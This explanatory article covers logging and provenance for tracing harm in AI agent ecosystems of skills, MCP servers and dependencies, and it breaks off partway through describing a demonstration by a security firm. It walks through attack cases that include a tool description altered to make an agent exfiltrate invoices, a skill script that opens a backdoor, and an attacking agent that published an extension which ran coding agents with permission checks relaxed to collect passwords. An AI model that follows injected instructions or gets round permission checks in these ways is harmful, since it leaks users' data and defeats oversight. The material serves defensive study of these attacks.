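# Provenance and invocation logging for attributing harm in AI agent ecosystems

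## Agents, their extensions, and the ways a bad component does harm

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Much of what an agent can do comes from components that outside parties wrote, including add-ons that let it search a database or fill in a form, and the software libraries those add-ons use. When an agent leaks a file or sends money to the wrong account, the cause may be any of these components or the model's own choices. Investigators depend on two kinds of record to find the cause. An invocation log lists which components an agent called, when, with what arguments and with what result. Provenance is the record of where a component, a piece of data or an action came from and the steps it passed through.

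### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF contract and email the summary to a colleague. The user's message first goes to the harness, the software that runs the agent. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action, including the user's message, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. A tool is an action the model can request, such as sending an email or running a command. The model only writes the request, giving the tool's name and arguments. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and usually writes the log.

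To read the PDF, the agent uses a skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for a format the company introduced in October 2025, describes how a PDF skill loads in stages. At startup, only the skill's name and short description enter the context. Once a request matches the description, the model reads the main file, SKILL.md, into the context. The folder also holds a guide to filling in forms, which the model opens only if the task involves a form. The harness runs the scripts and returns only their output, so the model acts on a result without seeing the code. Anthropic's example also uses pdfplumber, a Python library that extracts text from PDFs. Such a library is a dependency (software or remote content that a component needs to work), and it usually has a different author from the skill.

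The email goes out through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents under a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The harness asks the server for its list of tools. The model picks one, the harness sends the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result, which joins the context before the model chooses its next action. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the application that runs the agent and that no server should be able to see into another. A log on the email MCP server can therefore confirm what request arrived, but not why the model made it.

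A log entry that records only a tool's name, such as "search", identifies the action but may not show which component performed it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's name should be unique within its server but need not be unique across servers, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The servers may also share a name, and a server may change its list of tools over time.

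Skills, plugins and MCP servers are all extensions, meaning add-on components from another party. What an extension can access depends mostly on the environment it runs in. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers for skills. The operating system limits the agent's privileges, the harness determines which tools are available and who must approve their use, and the skill contributes instructions and scripts. A skill's author may list tools in the skill file's header, but the list only pre-approves those tools and does not stop the skill from using others. An installed skill can therefore use whatever files, network access and passwords the agent's session already has.

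### Harm through the context and harm through code

A bad component can do harm through text that enters the model's context and leads the model to take a harmful action with ordinary tools. Microsoft describes such a case in a finance department, where an agent answers questions about suppliers with three tools: a vendor database, an email connector and an outside MCP server that validates bank details. An update to the outside server changes the longer tool description that the model reads, but not the tool's name or user-facing summary. The new description includes an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the validation request, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent follows the instruction, and the server returns a plausible answer while passing the invoice data to an attacker. Each step uses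 a tool the company has approved and permissions the analyst already holds.

Once a model runs a component's code, the code can do harm without any further decision by the model. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a skill named math-calculator that was described as a tool for arithmetic. When a model runs the skill to do a calculation, a line in its script connects to an attacker's server and gives the attacker control of the user's machine.

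These routes leave different traces. When the harm comes through the context, the text that persuades the agent and the harmful calls both pass through the harness, so a log that keeps full descriptions and arguments can capture the whole sequence, even if no single entry looks wrong. When it comes through code, the harness log may contain only an unremarkable entry for a script that ran and returned a number. The theft appears in the operating system's records of processes, files and network connections. If the code runs on someone else's server, the user's side has no record of it. In Microsoft's case, the harness could log the invoices going to the validation server but not the server forwarding them.

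Liu, Chen and colleagues report that attackers tend to specialise. Among the malicious skills they confirmed, credential theft by code and manipulation of the agent by written instructions were negatively correlated, though the two methods can occur together. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and finds mostly conventional malware packaged as skills. A malicious software package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, whereas a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on a user's task. The skill's instructions can present the reading of passwords as "authentication setup", or ask the agent to install another component that does the damage. An investigator can then learn from the instructions why the program ran, but can learn what it took only from the program's own activity.

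### How a bad component gets in

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the threats from skills into seven categories with nineteen scenarios. The list draws on public reports and an analysis of the format's design, and it includes some scenarios that follow from the design but had not yet been observed.

| Category | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | Lookalike names; inflated rankings; hijacked repositories; references to non-existent packages that an attacker later registers; copies that survive a takedown |
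| Consent abuse | Authority wider than the skill's description; changes after installation; declared limits that some harnesses ignore |
| Prompt injection | Hostile instructions in the skill; hostile instructions in content the skill retrieves |
| Code execution | A malicious script; a dependency that an attacker later replaces; code fetched from the internet at run time |
| Data exfiltration | Theft of credentials; theft of secrets held in environment variables; theft of source code |
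| Persistence | Hostile text in the agent's memory files; altered configuration files |
| Multi-agent propagation | Hostile instructions that one agent passes to others |

How a component became bad matters as much for attribution as what it did. Some components are malicious from the day their author publishes them. Liu, Chen and colleagues picked out 4,287 skills with suspicious patterns from a set of 98,380, ran them in isolated containers containing fake passwords, and reviewed the results by hand. They confirmed 157 as malicious, and 54.1% of these came from a single actor who used a template to impersonate known brands.

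Other skills become malicious through an update. Li and colleagues explain that a user's approval applies to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so a changed skill keeps the old approval, and the framework does not notify the user of the change. An investigator who reads the current copy therefore learns little about the version that ran earlier.

A lookalike name leads a user or an agent to pick the wrong component because its name resembles a popular one. Attackers used lookalike names at scale in a campaign on ClawHub in early 2026. Even when the log is accurate, a reader who skims the name may mistake the component for the popular one.

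An attacker who hijacks an owner's account or repository can publish a harmful version of a component under the owner's real name, through the usual channel, to people who already trust it. An attacker can also use an abandoned account. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found 121 skills on two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. A stranger could have registered the old owners' names and replaced the contents. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads.

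The hardest case for a reviewer is a skill written in good faith that depends on a compromised library. If the skill's script installs the latest version of the library, an attacker can publish a malicious version after the review, and the script will install it on the next run. The skill's own files stay the same, and so does their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. A record that covers only the skill would show nothing wrong, and it would implicate an author whose only mistake was not specifying a version.

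Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, count negligent developers as a source of danger alongside malicious authors and attackers who compromise good skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found no evidence of malice in popular skills on the marketplace Skills.sh, but up to 9% had weaknesses such as insecure handling of passwords. An attacker can exploit such a skill without changing its contents, so the skill becomes part of the causal chain and its author is, in a sense, a victim.

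### How many skills there are

The published counts rise steeply, but they do not all measure the same thing. Liu, Wang et al. and Liu, Chen et al. crawled the same marketplace, skillsmp.com, a month apart. Holzbauer et al. combined three other marketplaces with GitHub and removed duplicates. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin et al., 2026) searched public GitHub repositories for every file named SKILL.md.

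| Collected | Count | What it covers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15,082 | Skills indexed by skillsmp.com, before filtering | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 73,193 | Skills indexed by skillsmp.com | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| By March 2026 | 238,180 | Distinct skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| July 2026 | 3,797,117 | Skill files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories, with 1,877,981 distinct contents | Destefanis and colleagues |

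Only the first two figures are directly comparable, and they show a nearly fivefold rise in a month. Part of that rise may be due to the marketplace indexing more repositories, since it lists skills it finds on GitHub. None of the counts includes private skills or MCP servers, and Destefanis and colleagues call theirs a lower bound because GitHub's search leaves out large files, inactive repositories and most forks.

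Half of the files in the GitHub count are exact copies of another file. Skills have no central registry, and developers reuse them by copying folders. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reconstructs who copied from whom and finds that only 20.9% of copies incorporate a later edit to their source. Security fixes therefore seldom reach the copies, and neither do malicious edits. Seddik also checked the method against 1,534 folders in which an installation program had recorded the true source. The reconstruction got the date right to within a week in 94.6% of cases but identified the recorded source in only 26.7%, because it tends to select a large catalogue that held the skill earlier. This kind of history is better evidence of how a skill spread than of who wrote it.

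Estimates of how many skills are bad depend heavily on the test. Liu, Wang and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills they analysed, but that figure includes both malicious and sloppy code. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 bad skills by running them, or 0.16% of their collection, though they ran only the skills that an earlier scan had flagged. ClawHub's own scanners marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 skills from other sources, all flagged by two scanners, and compared each with the project around it. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The comparison used only excerpts of each project and a careful attacker could pass it, but the result is hard to reconcile with nearly half of a marketplace being hostile. Scanners also disagree with one another. Of the 8,402 skills on Skills.sh that at least one of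 five scanners flagged, all five flagged only 33.

### Three questions behind "attribution"

People use the word "attribution" for three different findings. Microsoft's invoice case separates them well.

The harmful call was the request to the validation server with the invoice summary attached. A log with complete arguments is enough to find it.

The altered description on the validation server caused that call, although the vendor database supplied the invoices. To show this, an investigator needs the text the model read, the version of the server then running, and some reason to think the agent would have left the invoices alone without that text. A component's presence in the session is not enough to show that it caused the call. Pandey and colleagues ran skills in a sandbox and recorded what happened. They treat the behaviour they saw as occurring alongside a skill rather than as caused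 by it, because the agent might have done the same thing without the skill.

It may be unclear who is responsible for the component. The developer who pushed the update may have been the attacker, or someone may have stolen the developer's account. The finance team had also approved the server without a security review. Technical records can narrow the possibilities, but legal responsibility depends on separate rules.

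The answer to the second question can be "none of them". Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillGuard* that unsafe behaviour needs no adversary, because agents do not act the same way every time and one may take an unsafe step while completing a legitimate task with a harmless skill. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half of 6,309 marketplace skills can run shell commands, which would give an agent the means to take such a step. At the two highest levels of exposure, the skills judged benign outnumbered the flagged ones four to one. The choice of skill is also uncertain, because the model matches a task to a written description and no compiler checks the match. Destefanis and colleagues note that unclear instructions can lead to wrong execution with no error message.

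An investigation must therefore be able to conclude that no component was malicious. Investigators will be strongly tempted to blame one, because a suspicious component is nearly always present. At ClawHub's flag rate of 46.8%, and assuming flags are independent, an agent with five skills from that marketplace would have at least one flagged skill about 96% of the time, whether or not any of them had caused harm.

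## What a log of component calls records and misses

When an agent sends a harmful email, an investigator usually starts with the log entry for the call that sent it. If the agent from the earlier example emailed its contract summary to a colleague, a full record of that call might look like this, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
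| Run identifier | run-812 | Which session was this? | The link to the user's request and to the agent's other actions |
| Call identifier | call-07 | Which call was this? | The match with other systems' records of the same email |
| Parent call | call-06, a request by the model | What started this call? | Whether the main agent, a sub-agent or another tool started it |
| Time | 10:02:14 to 10:02:15 UTC | When did it happen? | The order of events, and a way to work out which version was live |
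| Component and version | mail-server 2.3.1, its hash, the tool send_email | What code handled the call? | The difference between two tools with one name, or between today's copy and the one that ran |
| Arguments | Recipient, subject, full text, hash of the attachment | What did the agent ask for? | The harm itself, if the email went to the wrong person |
| Result | "Sent", with a message number | What did the component return? | What the model read before its next action |
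| Permission used | Grant g-88 from the authorisation server | What entitled the agent to do this? | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| Approval | The user's name, the time, the text on the screen | Did a person agree, and to what? | Whether the user agreed to this email or to a different one |

A single missing field in a log can make it impossible to reach any verdict. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) works through several emails from a firm's document agent, using records made up for teaching. The firm's policy requires a grant for every outside email with an attachment. A grant is a permission from an authorisation server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

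The agent's log entry for one email contains a grant number. The server's log shows that a user approved that grant at 10:02:11. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. All three records have the same recipient and hash, so the email met the policy.

Another email went to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the agent's own chat window, but neither that log nor the server's complete log contains a grant, so sending the email broke the policy. A reader with only the agent's log could easily mistake the confirmation for the required approval, so permission and approval need separate fields.

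The agent's log entry for a later email records neither a grant nor a correlation identifier, a shared number investigators use to match entries across systems. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Zhao concludes that nobody can tell whether this email met the policy.

Real logs often have such gaps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed stored agent runs through a program that checks actions against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the program flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

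The parent field becomes important when agents hand work to other agents. According to an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on agent auditing, existing audit tools often capture isolated events but do not consistently show who delegated a task, what the user wanted or how permissions changed.

### What two published formats ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include a span for running a tool. The version available in April 2026 recommends recording the tool's name, description and a call identifier. Arguments and results are "opt-in", so they are missing unless someone has switched them on.

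The IETF's work concerns identity and permission. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how agents can use existing internet standards to prove who they are and obtain access. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and a version known as AIMS replaced it in September 2026. The July text of the IETF (2026) draft, the last before AIMS, requires audit events to record at least:

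- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the authorisation decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

Zhao found that the September text's seven minimum fields still include the action but omit the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, does ask operators to log these arguments.

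| Field | OpenTelemetry tool span | IETF minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Recommended | Correlation identifier required |
| Parent call | Built into spans | Not listed |
| Time | Built into spans | Required |
| Component | Tool name recommended | Tool or resource required |
| Component version | No field | Not listed |
| Arguments | Opt-in | Not listed |
| Result | Opt-in | Not listed |
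| Permission used | No field | Authorisation decision required |
| Approval | No field | Not listed separately |

A firm could meet the IETF minimum with an entry showing that its agent had permission to send an email for a certain user at a certain time. The entry would be the same whether the email went to the firm's lawyer or to a newspaper. According to a companion IETF draft, the original text also defines no signed record of the authorisation decision, so an outside auditor may have only the operator's word that the server allowed the action.

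By default, OpenTelemetry doesn't record tool call arguments, which contained the evidence of harm in Microsoft's invoice case. The agent attached a summary of unpaid invoices to a routine validation request, and a default span would show the call to an approved tool but not the invoices. The span might still include the altered tool description, because OpenTelemetry recommends recording the description of each tool the agent calls. But a malicious description can influence a model even if the model never calls that tool. The description would then appear only in the full list of tool definitions, which OpenTelemetry advises against recording by default because it can be large.

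These defaults are reasonable because prompts and results can contain personal data, they take up a lot of storage, and privacy rules may restrict who can read them. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference to it in the span. This also seems the best compromise for attribution, since it preserves the content without letting every engineer read it. The April text leaves a common format for those references to future work.

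The conventions also keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in each release from 1.37 to 1.41, including new details about tool calls in 1.38 and conventions for the Model Context Protocol in 1.39. Software that used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old format unless a user opts into the new one. Two harnesses on the same network may therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for one name will miss entries that use the other.

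### Why a skill is harder to log than a tool call

A harness can log the request and result of each tool call, but not every harness logs an equivalent event when the model uses a skill. In the earlier PDF example, the model may open SKILL.md and run the skill's script with the same file-reading and command-line tools it uses for any other document or program. The log then contains a file read and a command. If the harness leaves out arguments, the log also lacks the path that would identify the skill.

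It is also hard to tell when a skill stops having an effect. Its instructions can stay in the context for the rest of the session, so an email sent an hour later may or may not result from them. OpenTelemetry's April conventions define named operations for running a tool and invoking an agent, but none for using a skill.

Gao (2026), in *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents*, built a system called Skill Runtime Intelligence to reconstruct skill use from the records that agents already produce. The system does not control the agent or intercept its requests. For each agent product it has an adapter, a program that translates that product's records into a common format. It then arranges the events into eight stages, shown here with the PDF skill:

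1. **Request:** the user asks for a summary of the contract.
2. **Discovery:** the PDF skill appears among the available skills.
3. **Activation:** the agent selects it.
4. **Instructions:** the text of SKILL.md enters the context.
5. **Resources:** the agent opens any other file it needs, such as the guide to forms.
6. **Execution:** a script extracts the text.
7. **Artifacts:** the agent or script produces a file.
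8. **Outcome:** the task succeeds or fails, ideally with an outside check to confirm it.

A run can go wrong at any of these stages and still end in a plausible answer. For example, the script might fail and the model might write a summary anyway. Gao's system therefore assigns each stage one of five states: success, failure, expected but not seen, not supported by the adapter, or not applicable. If an adapter cannot detect activation, that stage stays unknown and does not count as a failure.

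Each claim about a run also gets one of four grades of evidence. An *observed* claim comes directly from a source record or an outside check, such as an entry showing that the agent read SKILL.md. A *derived* claim follows from observed records by a fixed rule. For example, if a log lists the file read as the parent of a later command, the system can link the two. An *inferred* claim is an uncertain explanation from a model or a rule of thumb, such as linking a command to a skill because the command ran soon afterwards. An *experimental* claim is an estimate from a controlled experiment, and Gao requires this grade for any claim that a skill caused an outcome.

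Most attribution mistakes are likely to occur where links shift from derived to inferred. Gao's system tries possible links in a fixed order. It first checks parent identifiers and explicit labels, then whether a skill was active and whether a file's exact path matches. These can support derived links. Closeness in time and a model's suggestion come last and remain uncertain. The exact path matters because a looser match could assign the activity of a skill called "pdf-backup" to one called "pdf". If two links of equal priority conflict, the system keeps both and marks the relation as ambiguous.

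### A test on three coding agents

Gao tested the system on three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Qoder. Each agent used a read-only auditing skill on small extracts from six code repositories, under seven conditions. One condition was a clean run. In four others, Gao planted a fault in the instructions, a resource, the execution or the output file. In the last two, the result either had not been verified or conflicted with its verification. With one run per combination, this made 126 runs, or 42 per agent.

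| Agent | Skill runs reconstructed | Failure-like events in runs with a planted fault | Failure-like events in clean runs | Fault located at the right stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| OpenCode | 42 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Qoder | 42 of 42 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 24 |

These figures measure the logging adapters, not the agents' reliability. Codex returned the expected answer in all 42 runs, and its records contained traces of the path to the skill's file, so it had evidently done the task. However, its adapter could not reconstruct a skill run from the available records. OpenCode gave the expected answer in 38 runs. Qoder gave it in all 42, including the clean runs in which its records contained failure-like events.

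An investigator could misread all three logs. If the Codex reconstruction shows no skill run, a suspected skill may still have run. Qoder's records contained failure-like events in every clean run as well as every faulty one, so finding such an event is not evidence of a fault. The lack of such events in OpenCode's records is just as uninformative. A product page could accurately list "failure events supported" for Qoder, even though those events did not distinguish clean runs from faulty ones.

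The test was small and used planted faults and particular versions of each product, so it cannot measure how often these problems occur in ordinary use. Still, the results show that an adapter needs testing on both clean and faulty runs before anyone relies on it. Gao recommends repeating the tests for every new version of an agent or adapter and treating untested versions as unsupported.

In a separate set of 60 calls, an outside check confirmed every success and failure, but none of the matched sessions contained an explicit failure event. Gao's system therefore displays the outside result beside the runtime record and never uses one to fill gaps in the other. On one remote Linux machine, the collector delivered all 400 test events and added only about 0.7 or 1.3 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, depending on the method.

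Investigators who use a language model to explain a long log still have to read the entries it cites, because a citation to a real entry doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right. Gao gave the 126 cases to the model Qwen in several forms. Qwen reported a failure in all 18 clean cases when given the raw events, but in none of them when the same cases were arranged by stage and grade of evidence. In a further test on 19 traces from a local database, Qwen cited real log entries in every trace, but the cited entries never supported the specific relation it had asserted.

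### Recording each transfer of state

Even a perfect record of tool calls would leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. A harness also summarises old messages, saves notes for later sessions and selects which notes to load again. Shah and Kathrotia proposed in November 2026 that the harness write a record whenever it moves information between the context, the full session history, long-term memory and the outside environment.

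| Transfer | What happens | Examples of what to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A web page, file or tool result enters the context | Source, trust level and content hash |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Hash of each item loaded |
| Compaction | The harness shortens older messages | User constraints kept and dropped |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later | The passages it came from, and who wrote it |
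| Consolidation | The harness merges or updates memories | Sources, and entries it replaced |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, origin of the inputs, approval |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | What it restored and what it could not undo |
| Delegation | The agent gives a task to a sub-agent | Task, permissions passed on, result |

Each record uses the same format, which includes the time, the acting component, the active permissions, and identifiers and hashes for the component's input and output. The output identifier in one record can appear as the input identifier in another, so an investigator can follow a piece of text through the system.

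Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction. The page is long, so the harness compacts the context and drops a rule the user had set. The agent saves text from the page to memory, and in a later session it loads that text and takes a forbidden action. A tool log for the later session would show the action and perhaps the memory lookup. With transfer records, an investigator could trace the memory back to the web page and see that the harness had dropped the user's rule.

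Compaction can lead a call log to implicate an extension that worked correctly. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite in which compaction methods kept, on average, only 17% of users' constraints. If a user says never to email anyone outside the company and the harness drops that rule during compaction, the agent may send such an email through a working email tool. The log would point to the email tool, even though the harness had removed the instruction that might have prevented the call.

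Rollback can hide an influence even from someone who has the full text of every request. To save time, model servers often cache text they have already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which cached state from an abandoned branch of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Their proposed record links each restored state to an identifier for the server's cache. Commercial model services may not reveal that identifier, and then the harness can only note that it is missing.

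Shah and Kathrotia built a version of the logger in Python and timed 20,000 transfers. The basic records and checks took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven kinds of transfer and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. These times exclude checks that need a model, such as judging whether a summary preserves the meaning of a user's rule. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte of records, plus the stored content they point to.

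They also compared the logger with two simpler ones on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with planted faults. "Right step found" is the share of faulty runs in which the method identified the exact step where the fault began.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Right step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
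| Transfer records, without model checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The test's design partly explains the gap. The planted faults included dropped user rules, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks, which the new records were designed to capture, and the simpler logs had no fields for many of them. The runs were also controlled tests, and Shah and Kathrotia call for broader trials on live systems. Removing parts of the full record gave a more useful result. The share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without the permission and cache fields, and to 83.3% without the record of what changed in each rewrite. If an operator can add only one thing to a log of tool calls, these results suggest it should be a link from each action to the text it drew on.

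Such a link still does not prove that the text caused the action. The design also assumes that the harness is trustworthy and that nobody can rewrite its stored records. An attacker could also steer the agent onto a channel that the harness does not log, which Shah and Kathrotia list as an open problem.

### What happens after a script starts

The fault types in that test did not include malicious scripts, and adding more fields to the harness log would not reveal what such a script does while it runs.

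If the harness kept every field in the invocation record for the math-calculator skill described earlier, the entry would show the script's name and hash, the numbers the model passed to it, the permission to run commands, the start and end times, and a correct answer. It would not show the connection to the attacker's server, because the script opened that connection without going through the harness. A person who approved the command would have thought they were approving only a calculation.

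A hash helps if someone kept a copy of the script, since an investigator can then read the code that ran. It helps less if the script downloaded more code while running, because the hash does not cover that code.

An investigator has to search the operating system's records, or files that the script left on disk, for whatever the call log misses. The call log can still provide the time and the command to start from.

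## Establishing which version ran and what it depended on

In the example log, the component that sent the contract summary was "mail-server 2.3.1". The publisher chooses that name and number, and how precisely they identify the code depends on where the component came from. The main registry for JavaScript packages, npm, does not let a publisher reuse a version number for different content. A skill copied from a GitHub repository may have no version number. If the installer took it from a branch such as "main", the user received whatever the owner had last put there.

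Red Hat (2026) describes this problem in plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user who runs the installer again gets the current contents of the repository's default branch, with no fixed version and no hash to check. Two colleagues who install a plugin a day apart can therefore have different code under the same name. The user approves only the installation, but that approval covers a chain of components. For example, a skill may use a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server. An investigator needs to know the version of every component in that chain.

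### Tying a call to exact content

A hash identifies a file by its contents, regardless of the file's name. A program computes it from every byte of the file, usually with a method called SHA-256, and anyone who uses the same method on the same bytes gets the same hash. For a skill, the harness can hash each file in the folder and then hash the sorted list of file paths and their hashes, so that adding or renaming a file also changes the final hash.

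The harness can identify what the agent received by hashing the files on disk as it loads them. A hash copied from a marketplace's catalogue may not match those files, because it identifies only what the marketplace meant to deliver. Neither hash shows who wrote the content or whether it is harmful.

The mail server also has dependencies. Its author may have asked for "any 4.x release" of a library that formats emails, and the installer picks one. A lockfile records the exact version, download location and hash of each package, including the dependencies of dependencies. With the lockfile from the day of an incident, an investigator can reassemble the same set of packages and compare it with the set from a day when nothing went wrong.

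Lockfiles have gaps that affect MCP servers in particular. npm leaves the author's ordinary lockfile out of a published package, so it chooses dependency versions separately on each user's computer at installation. Many users start an MCP server with a one-line command that downloads and immediately runs the package. The only record of what that command fetched may be in a cache folder, which the next clean-up deletes.

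A signed build record covers an earlier step, in which the publisher's source code became a package. Three projects supply most of the tooling. in-toto defines a format for signed statements that pair a file's hash with facts about the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies which facts a build record should contain, such as the source repository, build system and inputs, and grades how hard the record is to forge. At its third build level, the build system keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's own build scripts. Sigstore provides the signatures. It issues a certificate, valid for only minutes, that links a temporary key to an identity, such as a specific build workflow in a GitHub repository, and it records the signature in a public log.

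To check mail-server 2.3.1, an investigator would:

1. Take the package's hash from the lockfile and find the build record for that hash.
2. Verify the signature and the certificate behind it.
3. Confirm that the public log contains the signature, with a time at which the certificate was valid.
4. Compare the repository and workflow in the certificate with the ones that the real mail-server project uses.
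5. Fetch the source code from the commit given in the record, and read it.

Without step 4, a valid record from an impostor's repository would pass. A commit is a saved snapshot of a repository. Git, which most projects use to track changes, identifies each commit by a hash.

A bill of materials brings these details together for a whole system, listing the components with their versions and, ideally, their hashes and the links between them. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats. A company with a bill of materials for each laptop and server can find which machines contain a library without opening every project.

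| Record | What it ties together | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash taken at loading | A log entry and exact files | Who wrote the files, and what they do |
| Lockfile | A component and the exact packages chosen for it | That the computer installed those packages and nothing else |
| Signed build record | A package, its source code and the system that built it | That the source and the build system were free of tampering |
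| Bill of materials | A system and its list of parts | That the list is complete, or that a given part ever ran |

### A valid signature on a malicious release

In December 2024 an attacker released malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image recognition, that carried genuine signatures from the project's own workflow. The attacker had exploited a flaw in the project's automated build on GitHub to plant files in its cache, which build jobs reuse. The workflow then built version 8.3.41 with the attacker's code inside, signed it through Sigstore and uploaded it to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Computers that installed it downloaded a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

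Steps 1 to 4 would have detected no problem. Step 5 would have been misleading because the code in the repository was clean and the malicious lines entered during the build. Comparing the package with the repository revealed the difference. An independent rebuild can reveal such differences automatically if the project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes.

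The signature was still useful because it tied the malicious release to a particular run of a particular workflow, which directed investigators to the build system. A few days later the attacker used an old upload token to publish two more malicious versions. These had no such signature, which distinguished the two routes into the project. A valid signature on a malicious release is therefore good evidence of the route it took, but very weak evidence that its developers intended it.

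Publishing accounts cause a similar problem even when nothing is signed. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an attacking AI agent compromised the build pipeline of Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, and stole marketplace credentials. It used them to publish a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension started whichever coding agents it could, with their permission checks relaxed, and prompted them to collect passwords and keys. Tracing the extension to its marketplace account would have led to the victim of the theft.

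### Which skills took part in a run

An ordinary bill of materials for an agent might list forty installed skills, most of them irrelevant to any particular email. In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a Runtime Skill Bill of Materials (Skill-BOM) that covers a single run. It would record each skill's identity, source and version, how far the skill got into the run, and which permission decisions applied to which actions.

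| Stage | With the PDF skill | What the stage supports |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | The skill's folder is on the computer | The skill could have taken part |
| Shown to the model | Its name and description are in the context | The description could have influenced the model's choice |
| Activated | The text of SKILL.md is in the context | The instructions could have influenced later actions |
| Used | The agent opens the guide to forms or runs the script | Those actions are linked to the skill |

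The record would also list skills that the harness excluded or could not find, and cases in which one skill loaded another. If a company's policy kept a malicious skill out of the run, the copy on the disk could have caused the email only if a script or another agent reached its folder by a different route.

The links in a Skill-BOM show association but do not establish cause. Xia and colleagues note this limit for the last row of the table, where the record shows that the agent loaded SKILL.md and then the guide to forms, but not whether it followed them.

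The record needs to show when permissions start and end separately from when instructions do, because permissions can expire first. In one documented Claude Code example, the header of a skill for saving code changes lists three Git commands that the agent may run without asking. That approval lasts for one turn, but the skill's text can stay in the context for longer. If the agent runs one of those commands ten turns later, the skill may have prompted the command, but its header did not authorise it.

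The Skill-BOM is a proposed design that combines parts that already exist separately. Some tools already produce lockfiles for skills or a bill of materials for an installation. Snowflake's Cortex Agents log the selected skill, its input and its result, and a separate configuration identifies the skill's source. Someone still has to join such records with a shared run identifier and the exact skill version. A harness could write the whole record as the run proceeds, or an investigator could reconstruct it later from whatever logs survive, which takes less work until an incident happens.

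Existing products seem weakest at this kind of record-keeping. Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems with a four-layer reference design covering the supply of skills, their selection, the control of their actions, and evidence and feedback. Of the 15 ratings of "partial" or "not established", 14 were in the evidence and feedback layer. The researchers also warn that an incomplete Skill-BOM can create false assurance.

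### When the reviewed content is not what ran

Even a complete Skill-BOM with correct hashes would not have shown the change in a demonstration that the security firm AIR published in June 2026. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR got the skill accepted into a marketplace repository with 156 skills and around 36,000 GitHub stars, then advertised it on Instagram (The Hacker News, 2026). Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the marketplace Skills.sh, marked it as safe.

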